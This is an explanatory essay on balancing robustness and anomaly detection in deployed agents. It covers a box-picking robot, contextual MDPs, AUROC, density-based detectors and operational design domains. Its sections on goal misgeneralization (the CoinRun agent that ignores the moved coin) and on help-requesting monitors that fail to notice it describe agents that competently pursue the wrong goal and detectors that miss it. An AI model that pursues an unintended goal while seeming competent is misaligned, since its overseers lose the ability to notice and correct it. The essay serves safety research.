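# The boundary between robustness to small changes and anomaly detection in deployed agents

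## Robustness, invariance and anomaly detection in an agent at work

A deployed agent is a trained system that chooses actions in a real environment, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, or a language model that fills in web forms. Its learned parameters usually stay fixed once it starts work, but its surroundings change as bulbs fade, parts wear, suppliers switch packaging, and websites move their buttons. Engineers want the agent to keep doing its job when the surroundings vary in ways that don't matter, which is robustness. They also want the agent, or a monitor attached to it, to notice and report when something is wrong, which is anomaly detection. These two goals are in tension because training an agent to disregard variation can remove the information needed to detect a problem.

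### A robot that picks up boxes

Suppose a robot arm with a suction gripper and a camera lifts boxes off a conveyor belt and sets them on a pallet. Its makers trained it in simulation, where dropping a box does no damage, and then installed it in a warehouse. Tests for *RoboBPP* (2025), a benchmark for robotic packing, included a similar robot, an industrial arm with a suction gripper, in an office-supplies manufacturer's warehouse. Boxes that were stable in simulation were also stable there.

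The *environment* is everything the robot's control program has to deal with, including the belt, the boxes, the pallet and even the arm's own joints. The *state* is the condition of all this at one moment, such as where each box lies and how fast the belt is moving. The robot receives only an *observation*, here a camera image and a pressure reading from the gripper, and has no direct access to the state. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The *dynamics* are the rule, often partly random, that determines which state follows from a given state and action. If the arm jerks a heavy box upward, the dynamics determine whether the box comes along or falls. The *reward* is a number that scores each step during training, say plus one for a box on the pallet and minus one for a drop. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

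States, actions, dynamics, reward and a distribution of starting states form a Markov decision process (MDP). This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

Reward stands in for what an agent's owners want, sometimes poorly. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) describes toy grid worlds that each have a reward function and a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. In one world, the shortest path to the goal ran alongside lava during training. In the test, the lava moved over by one row and blocked that path, and the agent ran into it. One row is about the smallest change possible on a grid, so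 size is a bad guide to whether a change matters. It makes more sense to define a *small change* as one that stays within limits the designers have declared safe to ignore, whatever its size.

### Contexts, normal and anomalous

A single MDP describes one warehouse under one set of conditions. One complete setting of these conditions is usually called a *context*, written c. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives a typical list of the conditions trainers vary in simulation: mass and centre of mass, camera and force-sensor noise, lighting, texture and colour. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) introduced a function M that assigns each context its own decision process M(c), so the robot faces a family of environments with the same states and actions but different dynamics and rewards.

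*Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) adapted a later variant of this idea to anomaly detection. In its version, M(c) = {Tᶜ, Sᶜ}, the context c fixes both the dynamics T and the space S of what the agent can encounter. The context can change in the middle of a task, between one box and the next. Nobody tells the agent what the context is, so the agent or its monitor has to infer c from what it observes.

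They then split the set C of all contexts in two. Some are normal and all the rest are anomalous, so no context is both and none is neither. The goal is a function p such that

p(c) > p(c′) for every normal c and every anomalous c′.

The box robot's normal contexts might include boxes of 1 to 10 kg, any print on the cardboard and any setting of the warehouse lights. A 25 kg box, a torn suction cup or a person's hand on the belt would be anomalous.

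The formula doesn't determine where the line between the two sets should run, which is the hard part. Boxes of 9.9 and 10.1 kg behave almost identically but fall on opposite sides, and a perfect p would still have to rank them correctly. Müller and colleagues point out that developers have only a sample of the normal contexts to learn from and should expect no reward signal after installation, since scoring every action would take human supervision or expensive equipment. The robot therefore can't rely on a drop in its score to detect an anomaly.

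Because the sample is incomplete, we need to distinguish two terms that are often confused. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is unlike the data on which the system was trained. An *anomaly* is a departure from normal conditions that lies outside the declared limits. A purple box may be OOD for a robot trained on brown ones, but it is still normal if the designers said that colour doesn't matter. Anomalies are not always dangerous; a balloon drifting over the belt is an anomaly but most likely harmless.

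### Robust without being invariant

An agent is *robust* to a change of context if its performance stays acceptable. It is *invariant* to a factor if its output, or its internal representation, stays the same whatever value that factor takes. An agent can have either property without the other, though people often use the words interchangeably. If a robot lifts a box more slowly when its gripper's sensor registers a heavy load, and the box still arrives, the robot is robust to weight without being invariant to it. A robot that lifts every box at the same speed is invariant to weight, but it isn't robust to weight if it drops the heavy boxes.

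*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a policy with a memory, trained in simulations that varied the cube's size and mass, gravity and many other properties. The real hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with several fingers strapped together, though the researchers did not quantify those trials. To find out what the policy had learned about its surroundings, they trained a probe, a small separate network, to tell from the policy's memory alone whether a simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. The probe did no better than chance at the start of a run, but within a few seconds of handling it was right over 80% of the time, although nobody had trained the policy to record size. For the cube's mass, the probe's accuracy was only 50 to 60%, little better than chance.

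On the related task of turning a plain block, the probe's accuracy on size rose from 68% to 83% as the training simulations became more varied. The researchers think the policy stores what it needs to act well, and size presumably matters more to a grip than mass does. This only partly helps anyone who hopes to draw warnings from a policy's memory, because a property can be useless for the task and still be the first sign of a fault.

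Invariance also comes in degrees. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) measures it by altering the background or lighting of a scene, then dividing the distance between the model's representations of the clean and altered views by the average distance between representations of different scenes. Zero would be complete invariance, but a model can be robust without reaching it. *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (2026) compares two robot policies built on image and video generators. In the more robust one, robot training multiplied the variance of the representations of ordinary scenes by 13.4, while the displacement caused by irrelevant visual changes grew by factors of about 2.7 and 2.5 in the two components measured. The irrelevant changes therefore moved the representations further than before, but less relative to the spread of ordinary scenes.

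An agent's representation can contain information that the agent doesn't reliably act on. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that two robot models were unreliable at choosing the object their instructions named, even though simple probes could identify that object from the models' internals with essentially perfect accuracy. This is a good reason to define invariance on actions when the concern is how an agent acts, as Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) do in *What to Ignore, What to React*. They ask that a policy's distribution over actions stay roughly the same when the table texture or the surrounding clutter changes, and that it shift when the target object moves.

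Treating invariance as the goal also faces a more basic obstacle. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) considers a program that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at many hospitals. Invariance in the paper's statistical sense means that, once you have the program's representation of the image, knowing the hospital adds nothing to your estimate of the diagnosis. If hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, no representation can in general achieve this, and one that retains hospital-linked information may predict better on average. The paper studies prediction rather than action, but the same reasoning applies to box weight. If the right action depends on the context, an agent that ignores the context will get some of its actions wrong.

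### What the sensors show and how the world responds

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) distinguish anomalies that alter only the observations from those that alter the dynamics. Their example of the first kind is a smudge on the camera lens, which changes every image while the boxes behave as before. They stress that the smudge produces the same systematic error in each image, unlike the random noise injected in most earlier tests. A worn suction cup is an anomaly of the second kind, and may cause lifts to fail without changing the images. Some real events alter both, such as water that makes the belt shiny and slippery.

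*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer division, with five places where a change can enter: the starting state, the observations, the dynamics, the reward, and the way the policy runs on its hardware (compressing a network to fit a cheaper chip can alter what it does). It also describes a case in which two changes hide each other. At first, 70% of an agent's runs begin on the left and 30% on the right, and the camera reports the side correctly. Later the proportions are reversed, but someone has also mirrored the camera, so the first image still shows "left" in 70% of runs. Because the first images are statistically identical to those from before, no detector that examines them alone can detect the change. It can be detected only once the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong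 way.

*Semantic shift* can mean different things in image recognition and reinforcement learning. In image recognition, it means that new classes of object appear, such as a cat on the conveyor belt. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use it that way in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and contrast it with *covariate shift*, in which the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. A reinforcement-learning agent has no list of correct labels, only better and worse ways to act. For that reason, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, and Nasvytis and colleagues tie "semantic" to changes in the dynamics, such as stronger gravity. Plainer terms avoid the confusion: *observation change* for what the sensors show, *dynamics change* for how the world responds,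 and *new kind of object* for the cat.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A *detector* is a component that scores how unusual each input or stretch of behaviour is. The *threshold* is the score above which it raises an alarm. In *Progress Probes P²* (2026), for example, a probe estimates from a robot model's internals how far along the task is, and the score is the gap between that estimate and the progress expected from successful demonstrations. The monitor in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) pauses the policy when a failure score crosses its threshold, applies a correction and lets the policy resume.

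Suppose the box robot's detector scores nine picks. Five are normal, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Four are anomalous, with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. An alarm on an anomalous pick is a *true positive*, and an alarm on a normal pick is a *false positive*, or false alarm.

| Threshold | True positives (of 4 anomalous) | Missed anomalies | False positives (of 5 normal) | True positive rate | False alarm rate |
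|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also disturbs more normal work. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. Here the anomalous case scores higher in 18 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs; the exceptions are the anomalous cases at 0.5 and 0.6, which score below the normal case at 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 18/20 = 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

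Papers differ on which class they count as positive. Yang and colleagues choose *normal* and give normal cases higher scores, so their true positive rate is the share of normal cases that pass without an alarm. Flipping both the labels and the scores does not change the AUROC. A more serious limitation, which Nasvytis and colleagues point out, is that the warehouse cannot decide when to stop the arm from an AUROC of 0.9 alone. They also report *detection delay*, the number of steps that pass before a detector raises the alarm.

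### Which changes go where

Haider and colleagues simplify the problem by considering two extremes. Under a minor change, the policy should perform as well as before and the detector should raise no alarm. Under a severe change, they expect performance to suffer and the detector to raise an alarm. This leaves out the robot that manages to lift the 25 kg box. Müller and colleagues would want it to keep working and also report the box, so a single change can require both robustness from the policy and an alarm from the detector.

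Sorting changes by type also fails to settle which ones the policy should absorb, which the detector should report, and who should decide. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) points out that shadows can be irrelevant at one moment of a task and reveal an object's position at another. Relevance also varies from person to person. Water stains on the cardboard make no difference to the grip, so the robot's makers might reasonably train it to ignore them, but to the warehouse manager the stains could mean that the roof is leaking.

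## Why an agent needs both

The water stains illustrate a general problem that Müller and colleagues call the *generalization-detection dilemma*, where generalization means coping with conditions that were absent from training. They don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training can't include every condition an agent will meet, so the agent has to disregard variation that doesn't matter.
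2. The agent's objective determines what counts as not mattering.
3. Objectives for complicated settings leave things out.
4. An agent that disregards everything irrelevant to its objective will therefore disregard some things that people care about.
5. So something else has to notice them, either another part of the agent or a separate monitor.

Their example is an autonomous car whose only goal is to drive from one place to another on a highway. Engineers have good reason to train the car to drive the same way regardless of the towns, scenery and weather it passes. But smoke rising from a roadside forest doesn't affect the steering either, so the car may well drive past the start of a forest fire without reporting it. It would have met its objective without any malfunction. An anomaly detector could have flagged the smoke and referred it to an operator.

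Premise 2 is literally true of some training methods, which treat two situations as equivalent if both lead to similar rewards and similar later events. If the car earns reward only for progress along the road, these methods treat a hillside with smoke as equivalent to one without. Premise 4 describes only a tendency. The car's network may retain some information about the smoke, but nothing in its training ensures this. OpenAI's robot hand retained little information about its cube's mass.

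### Learning that never stops

A few agents face a world that training can cover. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so further learning can't improve its results. For most other agents, they list four sources of change after deployment. First, the agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a ride-sharing service sends a driver across town and alters where drivers are available. Second, hardware ages and seasons change. Third, the owners change their minds about what they want. Fourth, some situations are new.

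Unlike Müller and colleagues, Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed agent that still receives a reward signal should keep learning rather than only flag what is new. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that its developers update from user feedback every 1.5 to 2 hours. As a result, the tool showed 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%.

Continued learning would help the car much less. Even if the car still received a reward for progress along the highway, that reward would never teach it to report a fire. Müller and colleagues also warn against adapting blindly, because an agent that adjusts to every novelty comes to treat it as normal. They suggest using an anomaly score to decide whether the agent should keep adapting, in which case even an agent that never stops learning needs a detector.

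### A better objective

Rewarding the car for reporting fires would solve the forest fire case, but not the case of an overturned tractor in a field. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase there. Nothing in the robot's training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The designers can add vases to the training data only once they have thought of them, and new situations keep arising that weren't possible during training.

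Even a correct objective may not be enough. Müller and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to flawed specifications, but in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced such a failure with exactly the reward the designers intended. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The dilemma is therefore harder to escape than premise 3 suggests, because even if the designers leave nothing out, the agent may learn a different goal and disregard whatever is irrelevant to it.

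### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random reachable places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before.

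Moving the coin changes very few pixels, but it separates two goals, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end", that had earned the same reward on every training level. The reward gave the agent no reason to prefer the first, and the second was apparently easier to learn. The training levels varied in many other ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. A designer could reasonably have listed the coin's position among the changes the agent should handle, and the agent would still have failed.

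The training method also produces a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage. An engineer watching for a drop in this estimate would probably get no warning when the agent ran past the coin. In another test, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals.

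An agent doesn't always correct its behavior, even when it can observe a penalty. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it, although it could observe the negative reward it was receiving.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for goal misgeneralization. Let τ be the agent's trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions it went through. Then p_agt(τ) is the probability of that trajectory averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over policies that pursue nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low and, on average,

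p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

They calculated both quantities in a small grid world. An agent that went to the goal's old location and an agent that found the goal wherever it was both came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. An agent that had only memorized a route, and got stuck when its starting point changed, scored about 0.07. Only the low reward distinguishes the agent with the wrong goal from the agent with the right one, and the monitor of a deployed agent usually doesn't have access to the reward. The calculation also becomes intractable in large environments.

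### More robustness

Making an agent more robust doesn't necessarily remove the need for an alarm, because its skills can be robust while it pursues the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent was very robust in one sense, since its running and jumping worked wherever the coin was. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as misgeneralizing its goal if it is robustly capable at some other goal while doing very badly at the intended one. The paper also shows that training may produce such an agent whenever the training environment doesn't distinguish between two substantially different goals. More skill can make matters worse, because a capable agent can get much further in pursuing the wrong goal than an incompetent one, which mostly causes accidents.

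The evidence is more encouraging if the objector means a robust goal as well as robust skills. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper on the same phenomenon, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level.

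Other results are more mixed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) tested an agent meant to overcome the original failure. It got the moved coin 71.7% of the time, an improvement on about 59% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right.

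All these researchers already knew that the position of the coin or the cheese was the problem, which is much harder to know in advance. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether one can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained, using more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar environments for each. According to the paper, comparatively little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes the goal an agent ends up with.

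Designers can sometimes tell from reading a policy that the agent has learned the wrong goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this with a decision-tree policy trained in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Because the tree's rules are readable, designers don't have to devise a special test case. This works well for small problems, but a policy that drives a car from camera images is unlikely to fit into a tree that anyone can read.

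A commenter on *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly...*, an Alignment Forum post, took the objection further, arguing that a capable agent in CoinRun would treat the coin and the right-hand end as equally plausible goals, then try each or ask a human. The commenter added that an agent that couldn't do this would be too limited to be very dangerous. With the first claim, the commenter largely concedes the point, since asking a human is a way of reporting that something is wrong. The second claim concerns AI that improves itself, but an AI that drives a car can kill someone even if it can't do scientific research.

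### Testing detectors on the moved coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an ordinary detector would catch the moved coin. The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the right-hand end and a second, the "expert", with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. At each step a detector scored the situation, and if the score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step. The researchers varied the threshold and compared how often the agent got the coin for a given share of steps with help.

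Five of the detectors measured how undecided the policy was, for instance by the probability of its most likely action. The other approach was Deep SVDD, a one-class method, meaning it learns only from normal data. It trains a network to map normal observations into the smallest possible sphere, then scores how anomalous a new observation is by its distance from the centre. One version used the raw image and another used the agent's internal features.

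Every method did better than never asking for help. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, significantly outperformed all five action-based scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Using these detectors to decide when to ask therefore worked no better than deciding at random, which is a different comparison from an AUROC of 0.5.

The timing of the requests for help explains part of this. With the action-based scores, the agent rarely asked at the coin and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Deep SVDD on the agent's features led to requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin.

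To see how much better a detector could do, they trained two more help-requesting policies directly on the levels with moved coins, which a designer normally couldn't do.

| Input to the help-requesting policy | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both methods did far better than the others, but only the first responded to the coin. The second tended to ask for help near ledges, which worked because the coin was often on one. A monitor can therefore improve results a lot without detecting the anomaly.

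Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the features could retain some trace of the coin in a form that the second policy failed to use, but the conclusion fits what Langosco and colleagues found about the critic. It doesn't explain why Deep SVDD also did poorly on raw images, where the coin was visible. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the coin was too small to stand out from the backgrounds and monsters. A detector can therefore fail for two separate reasons. The agent's features may have lost the relevant information, and the raw image contains it along with a lot of irrelevant variation.

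Plaut reports a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the expert, once asked for help, keeps control until the end of the level. They also tested an ensemble, a detector that typically uses the disagreement among several networks as its score. Neither the ensemble nor Deep SVDD beat a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. The average returns lie between roughly 8.2 and 9.6 points out of 10, a narrow range that starts higher than in the *CoinRun* tests.

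In one of the two best methods, the agent asked for help when the probability of its policy's most likely action was low, although the same score had done worse than random asking in the earlier study. In the other, the agent asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer it spent on a level, the more likely it was to get help. Plaut points out that this rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. The change in the expert's role probably helped the action-based score for a similar reason, since an expert who takes over at the wall and stays in control can still go back for the coin. If reaching the wrong goal were fatal, the expert would take over too late.

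The coin might be an unusually hard case. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, comparing 23 methods of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments, including robot manipulation. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random did surprisingly well. Simple scores based on the policy's output significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

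In 15 of the study's 19 environments, help-requesting policies trained with access to the test conditions did better when their input included the raw observation than when they had only the agent's features or action probabilities. The study's version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels, not the position of the coin, so it doesn't replicate the earlier result. But the results across environments do suggest that an agent trained only to do its task often lacks the information a monitor needs, at least in a form that is easy to extract.

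### Generalizing and detecting together

Müller and colleagues conjecture that one agent can both generalize and detect anomalies, although the word "dilemma" suggests that designers have to choose between the two. For example, a box robot could lift the 25 kg box and also report it. The researchers leave open whether training for generalization damages detection.

The experiments with the moved coin give the conjecture some support. The policy that asked for help based on raw images worked alongside the original agent, whose training was unchanged. That policy had to be trained on the anomaly itself, so the result shows that the two abilities can coexist, but not that designers know how to get both. *InFeR* (2025) goes further by building the detector into the policy of a robot that navigates by camera. This detector outperformed existing detection methods and needed less computation than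 a separate detector. Theorists disagree about how far a single network can serve both purposes, which matters mainly for how to design the detector.

*InFeR*, however, is designed to detect novelties that are relevant to the task. This suits a robot that might otherwise crash, but such a detector would presumably not report the forest fire. The Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, the summary of a grant to the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, proposes nearly the opposite principle. An AI system should consider as many variables as possible, so that it can detect anomalies and unexpected side effects of its actions. For the car, that would mean a monitor with access to the whole camera image, including the hills that the driving policy has learned to ignore.

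### Harmless anomalies

Considering more variables also means finding more anomalies, most of which are probably as harmless as the balloon over the conveyor belt. Müller and colleagues reply that nobody can decide whether an anomaly is dangerous without first detecting it.

That reply is correct, but it shows only that the information has to reach a person or another system able to judge it by standards other than the agent's own objective. It doesn't show that the agent should stop or that an operator should be alerted immediately. The car can report the smoke and keep driving, whereas the coffee robot should probably leave the vase alone until someone answers. The balloon may need only a log entry. False alarms also do harm, because operators who get too many start to disregard them.

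A monitor can't report everything new, either. Every stretch of highway has a cloud or number plate that the car has never encountered before, so somebody still has to decide which changes the monitor may ignore.

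## Specifying which changes are small

The makers of the box robot would still have to make this decision if they used a statistical model. They could record a million ordinary picks, fit a model to the recordings, and have the robot ignore whatever is likely under the model and report whatever is unlikely. Many anomaly detectors work roughly like this. But what counts as likely depends on how the makers choose to record the measurements, and they have to make that choice however much data they collect.

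### Likely on which scale?

For a continuous measurement such as mass, "likely" usually means a high probability density, the probability per kilogram near a given value. A density-based detector sets a threshold that, say, 95% of normal cases exceed, and flags everything below it. Such detectors failed to flag photographs of house numbers after training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that such failures can persist even without the estimation errors that several researchers had suspected, because density depends on the scale of measurement.

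Their argument uses the standard formula for a change of scale. If an invertible function f turns each value x into f(x), the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|,

where f′(x) is the slope of f. The density falls where f spreads values apart and rises where f pushes them together.

Here is an invented example. Of the boxes on the belt, 90% weigh between 1 and 5 kg and 10% weigh between 5 and 10 kg, spread evenly within each range. The density is 0.9/4 = 0.225 per kilogram for the light boxes and 0.1/5 = 0.02 for the heavy ones, so an 8 kg box looks about eleven times less likely than a 3 kg box. Now the warehouse records something else about each box: the share of all boxes that weigh no more than it does. This is the cumulative distribution function, F. The 3 kg box gets 0.45 and the 8 kg box gets 0.96. The slope of F at any mass is the density at that mass, so

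p_new(F(x)) = p_old(x) / p_old(x) = 1.

On the new scale the values are uniform between 0 and 1, so every box has the same probability density. The change of scale loses no information, since anyone who has F can convert the numbers back into kilograms. But a detector that flags low densities can no longer distinguish a heavy box from a light one.

Le Lan and Dinh extend this to any number of measurements. They also show how to rewrite the inputs by altering a single coordinate so that the densities follow any ranking, even the reverse of the original. Checking whether the logarithm of the density is close to its usual average is a more refined test, but it doesn't help, because every input passes on the uniform scale.

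Camera images have no obviously correct scale, unlike a box's mass, which few people would record as a percentile. Engineers apply anomaly detectors to raw pixels, compressed files and the internal features of other networks, and rarely justify the choice. Distances between pixels, states or whole trajectories also have no obviously correct scale.

Le Lan and Dinh then propose a more controversial principle, that a detector with unlimited data should give the same result however one rewrites the inputs. appliedAI, a German AI institute, considers the principle too strong, as did the reviewers who rejected the paper from a 2020 machine-learning conference. appliedAI's counterexample involves scientists studying a particle whose state lies between 0 and 1. All states are equally common except in one short interval, where they are half as common, and the scientists want to find that interval.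 Their instrument can only show which of two particles has the higher state. They therefore record percentiles, which are uniform wherever the interval lies, so no method could find it from their data. It seems unfair to expect a detector to handle every rewriting if some rewritings make the problem unsolvable.

This objection refutes the principle, but the practical lesson still holds. Anyone who flags low densities has assumed that unusual things have low density on the scale in use, and both sides want that assumption stated openly. As a remedy, both discuss dividing the density of normal cases by the density of a reference distribution, such as one that describes expected anomalies. Changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose the reference distribution, and so decide beforehand what would count as unusual.

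### Naming the task

Ahmed and Courville (2020) argue in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* that a shift in the data is an anomaly only relative to a task. Their example is a kitchen with a bed in the middle. A program that classifies scenes should flag this as an anomaly, while one that recognises objects should just recognise the bed. If the kitchen made the object recogniser less certain, that would be a bias.

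Ahmed and Courville complain that the standard tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors skip the step of specifying which changes are small. Researchers typically treat one collection of images as normal and another as anomalous. The collections also differ in incidental ways, such as how people gathered and processed the pictures, so a detector can do well by picking up these differences. Ahmed and Courville want an object recogniser to be robust to a change of camera or image compression and to flag a new kind of object. They therefore suggest tests in which a program learns, for example, five kinds of spider and has to flag a sixth.

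As the forest fire example shows, an agent's designers have to name what people want to hear about as well as what the agent should do. A nuisance factor is irrelevant to both, so the water stains on the cardboard don't count as one.

### A tolerance table for the box robot

Once the designers have settled both questions, they can write down limits. They list the factors that vary, set a range for each, and test the robot inside and just outside those ranges, changing factors one at a time and in combination. Then they assign each region one of three responses: ignore the change, carry on but log it, or report it. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

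| Factor | Ignore | Carry on but log | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1–10 kg | 0.5–1 kg or 10–12 kg | Under 0.5 kg or over 12 kg |
| Size (longest side) | 20–60 cm | 15–20 cm or 60–70 cm | Under 15 cm or over 70 cm |
| Position (distance from the suction cup to the box's centre) | 0–5 cm | 5–6 cm | Over 6 cm |
| Lighting at the belt | 200–1,000 lux | 100–200 lux or 1,000–2,000 lux | Under 100 lux or over 2,000 lux |
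| Mass × position | Up to 20 kg·cm | 20–30 kg·cm | Over 30 kg·cm |

If two rows disagree, the more serious response applies.

The columns depend on more than how hard the job is. A box under 0.5 kg is easy to lift, but it is probably empty, and someone should check it before it reaches a customer. At 150 lux the robot still picks well, but a lamp may be failing, so a log entry helps whoever maintains the lights. Whether the robot should also stop when it reports a box is a separate decision.

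The middle column also makes the exact limits less important, because the only consequence of a box being just over 10 kg is a line in the log.

The last row covers factors that are safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose tests show that the suction cup starts to peel off at a torque of about 4 newton-metres. The torque is the box's weight times its distance from the cup. A 9 kg box gripped 1 cm off centre produces about 0.9 newton-metres, and a 3 kg box gripped 5 cm off centre about 1.5, so the cup can hold either. But a 9 kg box gripped 5 cm off centre produces about 4.4, and the robot will probably drop it, although its mass and position are both within the "ignore" range. The limit of 30 kg·cm corresponds to about 2.9 newton-metres, which leaves some margin.

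Designers who vary one factor at a time would never discover this. If each of the four factors has a low, middle and high setting, they need nine tests to try every setting with the other factors in the middle. Trying every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 tests, and with ten factors it would take 59,049. A common compromise is to test every pair of settings, which for four factors also takes only nine tests if designers choose the combinations well. Those nine would include a heavy box gripped far off centre, but could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a heavy box, a poor grip and dim light.

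Regulators of automated vehicles face the same issue. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on the wording of UN rules, points out that there are dependencies between the values of operating conditions as well as between the conditions themselves. For the box robot, position matters a great deal when the box is heavy but hardly at all when it is light.

A region belongs under "report" until somebody tests it. Each row also needs a sensor. The camera can measure a box's size before the robot touches it, but the gripper can measure its mass only once the lift has begun, so the robot may already be holding the box in the air when it detects that the box is too heavy.

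### Operational design domains

For self-driving cars, a statement of this kind is an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. An ISO vocabulary for transport gives the example of a system that drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the road is well maintained and has good lane markings.

The current automotive standard for writing an operational design domain (ODD) is ISO 34503, published in 2023. It sets requirements for a hierarchy of static and dynamic operating conditions and for the format of the definition. It applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions, since a vehicle that could drive everywhere would have an unlimited ODD. A draft of the standard also covers the *target operational domain*, roughly the conditions that the vehicle will actually face,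 which can differ from the ODD. If the warehouse starts to sell 15 kg bags of cat litter, the robot's target domain will extend beyond its ODD, and the robot will keep raising alarms even though nothing is broken.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, adapted the idea for machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's definition in full. Like the automotive definition, it refers to the conditions under which something is designed to function, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, but it applies to the AI component rather than the driving system. This refinement is sensible because an aircraft may be fit to land in fog when its camera-based runway detector is not. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*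 (2026), however, developers have had no further guidance on how to define these domains. The paper offers a table format for doing so.

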